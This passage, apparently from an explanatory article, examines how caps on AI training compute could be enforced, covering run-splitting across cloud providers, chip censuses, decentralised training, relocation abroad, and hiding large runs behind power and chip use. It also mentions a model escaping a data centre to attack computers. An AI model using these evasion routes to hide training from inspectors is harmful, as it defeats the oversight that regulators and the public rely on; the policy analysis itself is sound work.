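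Hyperdimensional points out that a customer could avoid the checks by dividing a run among several providers. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a customer could buy 3 × 10^25 FLOP from each of four providers and reach 1.2 × 10^26 without any of them seeing a run above the limit. A regulator could add up reports from all the providers, but it would need a lower reporting threshold and some way to identify customers who used several company names.

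Honest developers already buy compute from several providers. Anthropic, for example, has large contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda, so none of the six sees all the compute it uses. Google and Amazon also own shares in Anthropic and resell its models, which gives them a reason not to report Anthropic. Companies that own their data centres have no outside provider to check them.

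### Counting chips

Chips are easier to track than software because few companies can make them. The Berkeley professors note that only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the most advanced machines for printing chips, and that it depends on mirrors from one German manufacturer, Zeiss. Authorities could record new chips as they leave the factory, but they would also need a thorough census of those already in use.

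Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s each, 16 H100s would take 18 days to perform 10^22 FLOP, almost five years to perform 10^24, and nearly 500 years to perform 10^26. Finishing a 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days would take about 29,000 H100s, which would cost around $900 million at the same price per chip.

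Chip counts are therefore a reasonable way to enforce a cap on very large runs. They work much less well for RL with tools, since the earlier example took only 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in about a month. The developer would need a training method that saves memory, because a model with 400 billion parameters would barely fit on those chips.

A chip count also doesn't show what the chips are doing. The New Indian Express says that a data centre training its own successor looks from outside just like one answering questions about recipes. Reinforcement learning is even harder to tell apart from ordinary use, because much of its computation also goes into generating text. Inspectors need access to the developer's systems to check whether a model has tools and whether its sandbox works.

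### Training in several places at once

Decentralised training spreads one run over several data centres. Large companies have legitimate reasons to do this, such as a shortage of electricity at any one site. Splitting a run this way would defeat a rule that counted the compute at each site separately, but not one that counted the total compute used in the run.

Training across distant sites is harder because they have to exchange updates to the model. For the 400-billion-parameter model, one full exchange over a connection of one gigabit per second takes nearly two hours. A run with 900,000 steps would spend more than 180 years on exchanges if it made one after every step. If each site trained alone for 500 steps between exchanges, this would fall to about 133 days, and a link 100 times faster would cut that further to 32 hours.

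A few large data centres with fast links could therefore share a frontier run if the training method tolerated infrequent exchanges. Thousands of home computers would have far more trouble. Hyperdimensional also considered a frontier run on home computers unlikely, but expected decentralised training to improve because companies, universities and open-source developers would all benefit from it. Better methods would make smaller sites useful and spread the evidence of a run among more owners and countries, which would weaken enforcement.

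A rule that counts the base model's compute would also stop developers from splitting a run over time, but only if inspectors can rely on the records of earlier training.

### Moving abroad

A developer could also move its training to a country without similar rules. It can send code and data abroad in hours, but large data centres take years to build, and existing contracts tie companies to their suppliers. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon, for example, runs until 2036. A modest safety rule probably wouldn't be reason enough to move a frontier run, but a permanent ban might be.

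A government can still block sales in its own market of a model that a company trained abroad in breach of the rules. This gives companies a reason to comply if they want access to a large market. It does less to prevent accidents, because a model that escapes from a foreign data centre can attack computers anywhere before anyone tries to sell it.

### How large a run could someone hide?

An international rule would need checks that rival governments trusted. Scher and colleagues propose combining inspectors at data centres with intelligence work, supply-chain records, whistleblowers and monitoring of electricity use. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is fairly pessimistic about both domestic regulation and international restraint, though less so about domestic regulation.

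Nuclear treaties are an imperfect precedent. The 1963 test ban covered explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left out underground tests, which were harder to detect from a distance. The New Indian Express compares AI with nuclear arms control and notes that satellites can count missiles but cannot measure how fast a company is improving its AI. By that reasoning, an agreement on large clusters would be easier to verify than one on research methods or sandbox quality.

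The Berkeley professors say it might be impossible to detect someone training a small model on a single computer. But they estimate that training a model significantly beyond GPT-6 Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Anyone trying to hide such a run would have to convince the world that the chips were doing something else, such as serving customers. The professors are arguing that a pause is feasible, so their estimate is not neutral, but the cost and power use of so many chips make it plausible.

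Their estimate is less informative about a run of 10^26 FLOP. The 29,000 H100s in the earlier example would draw roughly 40 megawatts if each used 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. A government could probably hide that power use more easily than a company could, especially inside a large data centre with a legitimate purpose.

The professors also acknowledge that better training methods will make cheating easier to hide. If training a model to a certain level of ability takes 300,000 chips today and efficiency triples every year, the same training will take about 11,000 in three years. Inspectors would then have to monitor much smaller data centres to enforce the same limit.
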